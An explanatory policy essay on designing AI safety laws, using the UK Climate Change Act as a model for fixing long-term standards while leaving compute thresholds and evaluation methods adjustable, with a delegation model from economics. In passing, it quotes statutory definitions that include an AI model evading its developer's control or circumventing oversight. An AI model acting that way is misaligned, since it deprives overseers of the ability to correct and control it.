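# Designing AI safety laws: which standards and compute thresholds to fix, and which to keep adjustable

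## Laws that separate long-term standards from short-term targets

An AI safety law places duties on companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, to prevent severe harm such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three US states enacted such laws. Drafters have to decide how long each provision should last. A legislature may want to settle some matters for decades, such as the level of harm it refuses to accept. Other matters, such as the size of model the duties cover, depend on technical facts that can change within a year or two.

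One option is to write a law that separates long-term standards from adjustable targets. A long-term standard is a requirement that the legislature writes into statute for many years and intends to outlast the interests of the people who pass it. An adjustable target is a number, test or rule under that standard that a named body may change by a set procedure. One argument for this division is that companies have less reason to fight a distant requirement. A company can usually work out what a rule that binds next year will cost it, and it lobbies accordingly, but it knows much less about where it will stand in twenty years. The other argument is that technical numbers go out of date and a legislature is slow to replace them.

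### The UK Climate Change Act

The United Kingdom's *Climate Change Act 2008* separates a long-term standard from short-term targets. The long-term standard, in section 1, required the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to ensure that the country's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 were at least 80% below a 1990 baseline. It did not specify how to achieve this, such as how many power stations must close or what kind of car people should drive.

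A target 42 years away gives a minister little reason to act now. The Act therefore adds carbon budgets, which are legal caps on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under section 4 of the Act, ministers had to set the first three budgets, for the years 2008 to 2022, before 1 June 2009. Every later budget is due by 30 June in the twelfth year before its period begins, so the budget for 2038–2042 fell due on 30 June 2026. Twelve years is long enough for an electricity company to plan a power plant around the budget. It is also longer than two full parliaments, so the ministers who set a budget will seldom be the ones who have to meet it. This makes it easier for them to set ambitious budgets, but also to make empty promises.

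Section 5 ties the budgets to the standard at two points. The budget that included 2020 had to be at least 34% below the baseline, a figure raised by amendment from the original 26%, and the budget that includes 2050 has to meet the 2050 target. Ministers choose the path between those two points.

Ministers set each budget after receiving advice from the Climate Change Committee, a group of experts independent of ministers that the Act created. According to ClientEarth's *What is the Climate Change Act*, the committee recommends emissions targets to the government and reports to Parliament on the country's progress in cutting emissions. Ministers may reject the advice, but once they have set a budget, they can change it only in narrow circumstances. Stories of Change, an older guide to the Act, lists these as significant changes in climate science or in international or European law. The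 Act imposes no fine on a government that misses a budget. Much of the pressure to comply comes from the committee's published figures, which Parliament, the press and the courts can use to compare what ministers promised with what they did.

### How the Act has fared

The UK stayed within each of the first three budgets, though the recession that began in 2008 and the 2020 pandemic both reduced emissions. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who defends the Act, says emissions have fallen by almost 42% since it was enacted. That figure doesn't show how much of the decline the Act caused, because the UK was also giving up coal, partly because of gas prices and European pollution rules.

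Other governments have at least copied the design. The Climate Change Committee, which has an interest in the matter, lists Denmark, France, Mexico, Sweden and New Zealand among the countries that based their own laws on it. Stories of Change cites a 2014 audit in which 62 of 66 major countries had a "flagship" climate law, but adds that few were as stringent.

There is better evidence on how the two layers work than on emissions. In June 2019 the government raised the 2050 target from 80% to 100%, the level usually called net zero, at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The amended *Climate Change Act 2008* shows that a ministerial order did this by replacing a single figure in section 1, and the budgets and the committee carried on as before. Section 2 lets ministers change the percentage on stated grounds, such as significant developments in scientific knowledge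 about climate change. When Parliament fixed the long-term standard, it also set a procedure for changing it and limited the permissible reasons.

The budget procedure also kept working after two opposition parties, the Conservatives and Reform UK, promised to abandon net zero policies. In 2026 Energy Secretary Ed Miliband committed the government to a seventh budget that would cut emissions by 87% by 2040, as Beament reported in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*. The figure followed the committee's advice and still needed Parliament's approval.

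Their promises extend to the standard itself. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the whole Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) disputes this plan in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. After the summer of 2026 a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, was due to ask the House of Commons to abolish both the Act and the committee, but the party dropped the request the night before. Heylings acknowledges that the reason may have been procedural, since Bowie had just become the party's energy spokesman and the procedure he planned to use is for backbenchers. According to Lynch in *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws*, Reform UK has put "the net-zero order" on a list of 25 laws that it would repeal on entering government, though its spokesman did not specify which order he meant.

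The Act remains in force, but the Conservative Party, whose government changed the target to net zero in 2019, promised in 2025 to repeal it. The drafters in 2008 could control the grounds on which a minister may alter the target, but they could not stop a later Parliament from repealing the Act by an ordinary majority.

### Compute, frontier models and safety frameworks

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute as their measure, much as climate law uses tonnes of gas. To train a model, a developer runs very large quantities of data through it and adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

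For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to do this.

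A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Compute thresholds appeal to legislatures because a company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, before there is a finished model to test. However, compute is only a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a useful source for the remaining terms because New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.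 For example, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its initial run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would qualify, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

The heavier duties depend on a second test, based on revenue. They apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

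"Catastrophic risk" also has a numerical definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count.

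An evaluation tests what a model can do or whether its safeguards work. A tester might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, or try to persuade it to comply with a dangerous request. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how it assesses them, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the results and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

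Those thresholds belong in the developer's safety framework (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework"), a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The document must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also follow the framework. In New York, a large developer that doesn't do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

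This arrangement differs from the British one in who makes the adjustments. UK ministers set each carbon budget after an independent committee publishes its advice. Under SB 53, the company sets the risk thresholds that bind it, and it may loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Statutes, regulations, technical standards and guidance

A rule's legal form largely determines who can change it and how fast. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and normally only the legislature can amend it. California wrote the 10^26 threshold into SB 53 itself, so changing it requires a new bill, although a state department will advise on the definitions every year.

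A regulation is a binding rule that a minister or agency makes under delegated power, which the legislature grants by statute. The British order of 2019 is a regulation. So would be any rules from the new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can implement that state's law and consider further reporting requirements. In EU law, however, a regulation is legislation that applies directly in every member state. The EU AI Act is a regulation in that sense, and its legal status is closer to that of a statute.

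Technical standards specify in detail how to do or measure something, and usually come from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. They are compulsory only when a law or contract requires them. SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework. Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law or what it considers good practice, and is usually not binding.

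These categories can overlap. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its terms are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state rule, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the document's terms.

### AI laws in force or enacted

California was the first US state to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then negotiated an amended version with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York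 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law.

Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The enacted statute, *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds to define catastrophic risk. The Illinois compute threshold, revenue threshold and reporting deadline below come from the earlier engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

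| Law | Compute threshold | Who is covered | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | All: technical documentation and a summary of training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Systemic risk: evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 for these duties |
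| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement renewed at least every two years | 1 January 2027 |
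| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by presidential decree | For the safety duties, operators of AI systems above the threshold | Risk assessment and mitigation across the system's life, incident monitoring and response | 22 January 2026 |

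The EU threshold is a tenth of the others. A provider that crosses it may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, whereas the figure is conclusive in the three states. South Korea's legislature left the number out of its statute. Although the table shows different deadlines for the three American states, all three require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

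None of the three state laws has a counterpart to the UK's 2050 target. The laws fix the threshold at which they apply and the procedures developers must follow, which involve documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. They define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, but do not require developers to keep that risk below any stated level. In a finding at the start of SB 53, California's legislature states that it intends to increase transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

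### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress had enacted no equivalent by the start of December 2026. The main bill was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model in an emergency. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. Trahan's office said that the legislation would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared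 Committee this Summer*. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors and a much more restrictive rival, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists; Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month. Trahan then began to rework the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, and she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarize in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Outside Congress, the AI company Anthropic has put forward its own draft bill, and OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have each issued a blueprint for federal legislation. Any bill that fails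 to pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

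## Deciding what to fix and what to leave adjustable

Whoever redrafts these bills for the new Congress will have to decide, for each provision, whether to fix it in the statute or let someone change it later. Fixing a provision makes it harder for opposing interests to weaken it later, while leaving it adjustable lets someone update it with knowledge that arrives after the law passes. These aims conflict because anyone with the power to correct a rule can also use that power to relax it.

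### Why a legislature might bind its successors

Even if nobody lobbied, there would still be a reason to fix rules. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider a government that shares the public's goals, knows the effects of its actions and makes the best decision available at every moment. They show that it can still do worse than a government that commits itself to a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start stops being best once people have acted.

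One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer no houses but would want dams and levees to protect any that were built. If the government were certain to refuse flood protection, people would not build there. But builders know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. Without a law against building, they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once a product has been invented, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

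Everyone in these examples thinks ahead. The later government considers the whole future when it decides to build the dams, but it has no reason to consider how the expectation of dams affected the earlier decision to build houses. Money & Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to taxes and to the rules that keep banks sound.

The flood plain problem could also arise with a safety law. Suppose a statute forbids the release of a model without certain safeguards but lets a regulator waive the requirement. A developer might spend a billion dollars on a model without the safeguards, sign up hospitals and banks as customers, and then ask for a waiver. By then, granting the waiver may be better than refusing it. If developers foresee this, they have less reason to build the safeguards. Removing the regulator's power to waive the rule solves the problem, as long as developers don't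 expect the legislature to grant an exemption instead.

Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers understand the effects of their policies. Drafters of AI law often don't, which is the main reason to leave some provisions adjustable. For example, a permanent ban on building in a flood plain does harm if the river changes course.

### A model of delegation

A standard way to compare these two risks in economics is to treat the legislature as a manager who must decide how much freedom to give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) traces this line of research to papers by Holmström from 1977 and 1984. A simple version of this model takes only a few lines of algebra.

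Let x be the right level for some provision at a future date. The legislature doesn't know x, but its best guess is m, and x varies around m with variance s². An agency will observe x then, but it has a bias b, so it will choose x + b. Assume that the harm from a wrong setting equals the square of the error, so an error twice as large does four times the harm.

If the legislature fixes the provision at m, the expected loss is E[(x − m)²] = s². If it gives the agency full discretion, the error is always b and the loss is b². The legislature should therefore fix the provision when b² is greater than s², that is, when the agency's bias is larger than the typical surprise.

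Two invented cases show how this works. Errors in both are given in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 0.3 means a factor of about two.

Suppose that s = 1 and b = 0.4 for a compute threshold. This means the right threshold could easily be ten times higher or lower than the legislature guessed, while an agency under pressure from developers would set it about 2.5 times too high. The expected loss is 1 with a fixed threshold and 0.16 with agency discretion, so the legislature should let the agency set the threshold.

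For a definition of catastrophic harm, suppose that s = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Views about how many casualties make a catastrophe shift by a factor of only about 1.6, but the same agency would set the number about three times too high, raising California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries to roughly 160. The loss is 0.25 with agency discretion and 0.04 with a fixed definition, so the legislature should write the definition into the statute.

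Only surprises count towards s². If everyone expects the right number to halve each year, the statute can include a schedule that halves it. The time between amendments also matters, because technical changes tend to last. Halac and Yared study this kind of persistence in budget rules, where a government biased towards present spending privately observes lasting shocks to the economy. If x drifts at random, its variance grows in proportion to the time since the legislature last acted. Suppose it grows by 0.25 a year, so that s reaches 1 after four years. A fixed compute threshold then becomes worse than delegating to the biased agency after about eight months. Few legislatures can amend a statute every few months, but one that could would have little need to delegate.

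So far the model has assumed that the legislature's guess is right on average and that the agency observes x perfectly. If the guess is off by g, the loss from a fixed rule is s² + g². If the agency makes random errors with variance e², the loss from discretion is b² + e². An agency with no technical staff might have e = 1, which would raise the loss from its discretion over the compute threshold from 0.16 to 1.16. The fixed threshold would then be slightly better, even though it goes out of date.

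Critics of early AI legislation argue, in effect, that g is large. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, say that legislators who act quickly will get the details wrong and that the errors will last. This is because companies reorganize their business around a new statute, and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it. A large state can also spread its mistakes to others. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's flammability rule for furniture fabric, which became a national standard in practice and led manufacturers to use flame retardants whose harm to health became clear only later. They expect compute thresholds to go wrong in a similar way, as ordinary models pass the ones set for a few exceptional models.

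This is a good argument against fixing technical numbers, where s is also large. It is a weaker argument against fixing a provision such as the definition of catastrophic harm, which depends much less on how engineers build models. Delay can also make errors harder to correct, because developers will make some early choices about technology and governance while a legislature waits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how such choices in the early internet shaped what was possible for a long time afterwards.

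Part of the objection still holds, because a legislature can also make lasting mistakes in the structure of a law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example from the EU AI Act, which attaches certain duties to models instead of the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one, with a new set of duties. The power to adjust a threshold doesn't resolve that. Dickinson and Frazier dislike the durability of fixed provisions, but that durability is also the reason to fix them, so a drafter can't have the protection without some risk of preserving a mistake.

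### A floor with freedom above it

A legislature can also set a limit and let the agency choose freely on one side of it. Amador and colleagues work out when this is best, using the example of a person who plans to save but knows they will be tempted to spend. When the time comes, the person learns something nobody else can observe about how much they need to spend, such as how badly they want or need a purchase. They also give future consumption only a fraction β of the weight they gave it when planning. A β of 1 means no temptation, and lower values mean stronger temptation.

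The person could commit to saving an exact amount, which would prevent overspending but ignore the new information, or they could leave themselves completely free. The paper finds that, under a condition on how the needs are distributed, the best plan is to require a minimum level of saving and allow any choice above it. People with modest needs then save what they like, while everyone with a need above a certain size saves exactly the minimum.

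A tempted person whose need has size θ behaves like a planner whose need has size θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and the largest possible need is 1.5. A person with a need of 1.3 will want to spend as if it were about 1.6, which is more than the planner would allow in any circumstances. The same is true of everyone with a need above 1.2, so treating them all alike loses nothing. The paper shows that the minimum should bind at a need somewhat below 1.2, and that it should rise as temptation grows.

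The condition on the distribution is that large needs must not become rare too quickly. For a smooth distribution with density f, the quantity θf′(θ)/f(θ) must not fall below −(2 − β)/(1 − β), at least up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. With β = 0.5 the limit is −3, and with β = 0.9 it is −11, so the condition is easier to meet when temptation is weak. If it fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that forbids a middle range of choices, because more people would then move to higher saving than to lower.

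Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", which means requiring a person to waste resources in order to make a particular choice. A rough equivalent in regulation would let an agency choose a looser setting only after a slow and expensive procedure. A plain minimum is therefore a good design in many cases, though not always the best one.

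The delegation model gives a rough idea of how much a limit can help. A higher compute threshold covers fewer models, so the legislature can guarantee a minimum level of protection by setting a ceiling on the threshold. In a third invented provision, with s = b = 0.5, a fixed rule and full discretion both produce a loss of 0.25. If every value of x within a range is equally likely, a well-placed ceiling reduces the loss to about 0.15. For the compute threshold described earlier, the best ceiling would be about 21 times the legislature's guess, and it would reduce the loss under discretion from 0.16 to about 0.14. For the definition of catastrophic harm, the best ceiling is the legislature's own guess, which would leave the agency no freedom in practice because it always wants a higher number.

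Amador and colleagues apply their results to constitutional limits on spending, where citizens value public spending but the administration in power values it even more. A legislature that expects a future regulator to be too lenient is in a fairly similar position to those citizens. A drafter would still need to check several of the model's assumptions before relying on it.

The model assumes that only the agency can observe the relevant facts. If outsiders can verify them, the legislature can write a formula into the statute instead of giving the agency discretion. The model also assumes that nobody can pay the agency to choose well, which is realistic for a public regulator. Finally, it sets an upper limit on how large a surprise can be. The paper finds that full flexibility is best for some distributions without such a limit, and nobody knows how far a breakthrough in AI could move the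 right setting.

The direction of the bias matters most. The model assumes that the later decision-maker always leans the same way, but an AI regulator might be too lenient under one government and too aggressive under the next. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared, in their view, to use powers designed for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish it for its position in a contract negotiation. If the bias could go either way, the statute needs to limit both how lenient and how aggressive the regulator can be.

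Finally, the saver in the model can't undo the commitment, which could be money put into an account that stays closed until the second period. A legislature can't lock in a law this way, as the promises to repeal the UK's Climate Change Act show.

### General principles and specific rules

A provision can be permanent without being specific. A statute requiring developers to take "reasonable care" could stay the same for fifty years while the precautions that count as reasonable change completely. Such general wording lets whoever interprets it adjust what the law requires, and the interpreter might be a court, a regulator or the company itself.

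The delegation model applies to each of them. SB 53 lets developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer knows more about its models than any regulator, so its e is small, but it has the most to gain from a lenient threshold, so its b is large. A court is less biased but usually has much less technical knowledge.

Specific rules work best when a company must know in advance whether a duty applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an unclear definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident. A compute threshold avoids much of this uncertainty. A definition based on what a model can do matches the legislature's purpose more closely, but developers generally can't apply it until they have trained the model, and the tests are hard to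 design well.

General principles are better than specific rules where regulators don't yet know which precautions work. If the statute names a particular safeguard, developers have to adopt it even after someone finds a better one. As evidence builds up, the regulator can turn parts of the principles into rules.

Some laws combine the two. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, described the models it covered as those that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It required the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the department did so, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. A legislature can do the same by putting the purpose in the statute, letting an agency set the threshold, and supplying an interim one.

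If general principles adapt so well, AI may not need a new statute at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the fullest case that it usually doesn't, because the general law of injury, contract, fraud and crime applies to everyone and already covers most of what AI might do. He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then pass laws that burden it. He argues that legislators can't gather the detailed knowledge that good technical rules require, that large technology companies will shape the rules, and that agencies find their own procedures so burdensome that they stop updating them.

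He and Frazier give examples. If a company keeps publishing a chatbot's false statements about someone after learning they are false, a court can apply ordinary defamation law. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the maker gave adequate warnings and whether the operator was careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about how products fail that no legislature could have predicted.

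This argument is persuasive for everyday harms but weaker for the harms that frontier AI laws address, because courts normally award damages after someone has been injured. The prospect of damages does encourage care, but less so when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible, in which case the lessons of a lawsuit would come too late. Dickinson and Frazier answer that courts have long dealt with complicated technologies such as aviation and pharmaceuticals. But regulators must also approve aircraft designs and drugs before companies can sell them.

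General law also has gaps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Winter and Bullock argue that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, even though the release might have caused serious damage. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new and systemic risks may need targeted statutes, if the statutes are temporary and include reviews. So they disagree with supporters of AI safety laws partly about how many such risks exist.

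### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They think that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody can yet tell what risks it will bring or how best to control them. They want governments to start preparing now because AI's military importance means it will need some government oversight, and the institutions to provide it will take years to build. Bullock (2026) restated the case in July as an alternative both to industry self-regulation and to a ban on development until companies prove that their systems are safe.

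The strategy calls for a good deal of legislation now. Winter and Bullock want developers to publish safety information, send more sensitive details to the government, and later undergo independent audits. They also want whistleblower protections, better government testing of models and much more money to hire experts. These duties are light compared with the stakes. By their estimate, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would postpone most rules about how to build or release models until the need is clearer, because governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

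In the delegation model, spending on staff and testing reduces e, the agency's random error. This makes every adjustable provision work better, so it's worth doing under almost any law. It doesn't reduce b, so an agency full of excellent engineers can still be too lenient or too aggressive. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the second danger and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agency.

Waiting also assumes that the legislature will be able to act later. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against a broad ban on state AI laws, which Congress would find hard to reverse, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress would act promptly once a danger became clear. Acting would also be harder by then, because companies will have customers and investments that depend on the absence of a rule.

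Legislators could enact a duty now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock include such conditional rules among their suggestions, so their strategy is close to a law that separates long-term standards from adjustable targets. The remaining dispute is whether to write the long-term standard today. Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do is a strong reason to delay technical requirements, but a weaker reason to delay deciding how much risk of mass casualties the public should accept, because that decision doesn't depend on which model creates the risk.

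### Sorting the provisions of a model statute

No one has measured s or b for the provisions of an AI law, so drafters have to estimate them. Six questions help:

1. How far could the right answer move, in ways nobody can predict, before the legislature is likely to amend the statute?
2. Who would adjust the provision, and which way would they lean?
3. Would companies or employees behave differently now if they expected it to change later?
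4. Does the body that would adjust it know more than the legislature, or could it with enough staff?
5. Is there a setting so loose or so strict that no plausible evidence would justify it?
6. If the setting is wrong, can someone correct the mistake before it does permanent damage?

The sixth question corrects for a weakness in the model, which treats errors in both directions as equally harmful. A threshold that is too high may leave a dangerous AI model outside the law, which is worse than the unnecessary paperwork some companies do when the threshold is too low. This is a reason to set the threshold's ceiling lower than the arithmetic alone would suggest.

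The table applies these questions to ten provisions that a model statute might contain.

| Provision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to limit catastrophic risk | Fix | It expresses what the public will accept, and pressure to relax it will grow as more businesses depend on AI |
| Definition of catastrophic harm | Fix, with dollar amounts linked to inflation | New technical knowledge changes it little, and an agency could empty the law by raising the numbers |
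| Compute threshold | Adjust, below a fixed ceiling | The right number may move a long way, but some numbers would exempt every model of concern |
| Measure used to identify frontier models | Adjust, for a purpose fixed in the statute | Compute may stop being a good guide to what models can do |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Adjust, between fixed limits | Small companies need reassurance, but a permanent figure may exclude a dangerous developer |
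| Duty to evaluate models before release | Fix | Developers plan their testing early and should not expect a waiver |
| Evaluation methods and pass marks | Adjust | Testing is a young science, and an agency can learn faster than a legislature |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Fix a maximum that the regulator may shorten | Experience may show that faster reports are practical, but hardly any evidence would justify a delay of months |
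| Protection for whistleblowers | Fix | An employee who reports a danger today needs the protection to exist next year |
| Procedure for making adjustments | Fix | An agency that could rewrite its own limits would have full discretion |

The row on the measure follows Bommasani and colleagues' advice that policymakers plan for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. Updating the value alone may not be enough. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how American export control officials in the 1990s repeatedly raised the processing speed that defined a supercomputer, until the unit of measurement itself became obsolete and the controls did little for several years.

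It is harder to decide whether to fix the revenue test or keep it adjustable. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, similarly covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027 but fixed the cost figure in the statute. Winter and Bullock think the legislature probably added the figure to reassure start-ups, which feared that the agency would extend the law to them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That sum leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it still suggests how quickly a fixed cost threshold can exclude a capable model. The bill could have kept most of the reassurance by letting the agency lower the figure, but not below a stated minimum.

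Even the provisions marked "fix" need care with numbers. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses half its value in about 23 years. A definition of catastrophic harm with a $1 billion threshold that isn't indexed to inflation would gradually cover smaller disasters without anyone deciding that it should.

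## Writing the long-term safety standard

A duty to limit catastrophic risk is the provision a legislature has most reason to fix in statute, but it is easy to write badly. The law can define the harm that developers must prevent, cap the probability of that harm, list the risks that every developer must address, or require developers to match the best available practice. Most laws and proposals combine these approaches, each of which can become ineffective in a different way.

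### Defining the harm

SB 53 sets its thresholds for "catastrophic risk" at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. Under the State of California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, a state department recommends each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". An earlier draft of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Choosing between 50 and 100 means deciding how much harm the public should tolerate, and technical progress won't make either number obsolete.

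The definition is less precise about probability. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such a harm, and a court could read "material" as one in ten or one in a hundred thousand. SB 53 also doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

Companies' own documents have the same gap. The AI company xAI says it focuses on requests with a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because "non-trivial" doesn't specify a probability.

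SB 53 also covers less than its thresholds alone would, because the harm must come from a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures of $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2024 across 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 per complaint. A model that doubled these losses through many small frauds could cause more than $16 billion in damage a year without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

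*California SB 53* (2025) counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this excludes a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, unless the model also escapes someone's control. A drafter who copies the definition should decide whether to keep that limit.

### A ceiling on probability

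A legislature can set a limit on how likely the harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this limit a risk threshold. They distinguish it from a capability threshold, which describes something a model can do that should trigger extra safeguards, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Two-limit systems like this commonly require an operator whose risk falls between the limits to make it "as low as reasonably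 practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

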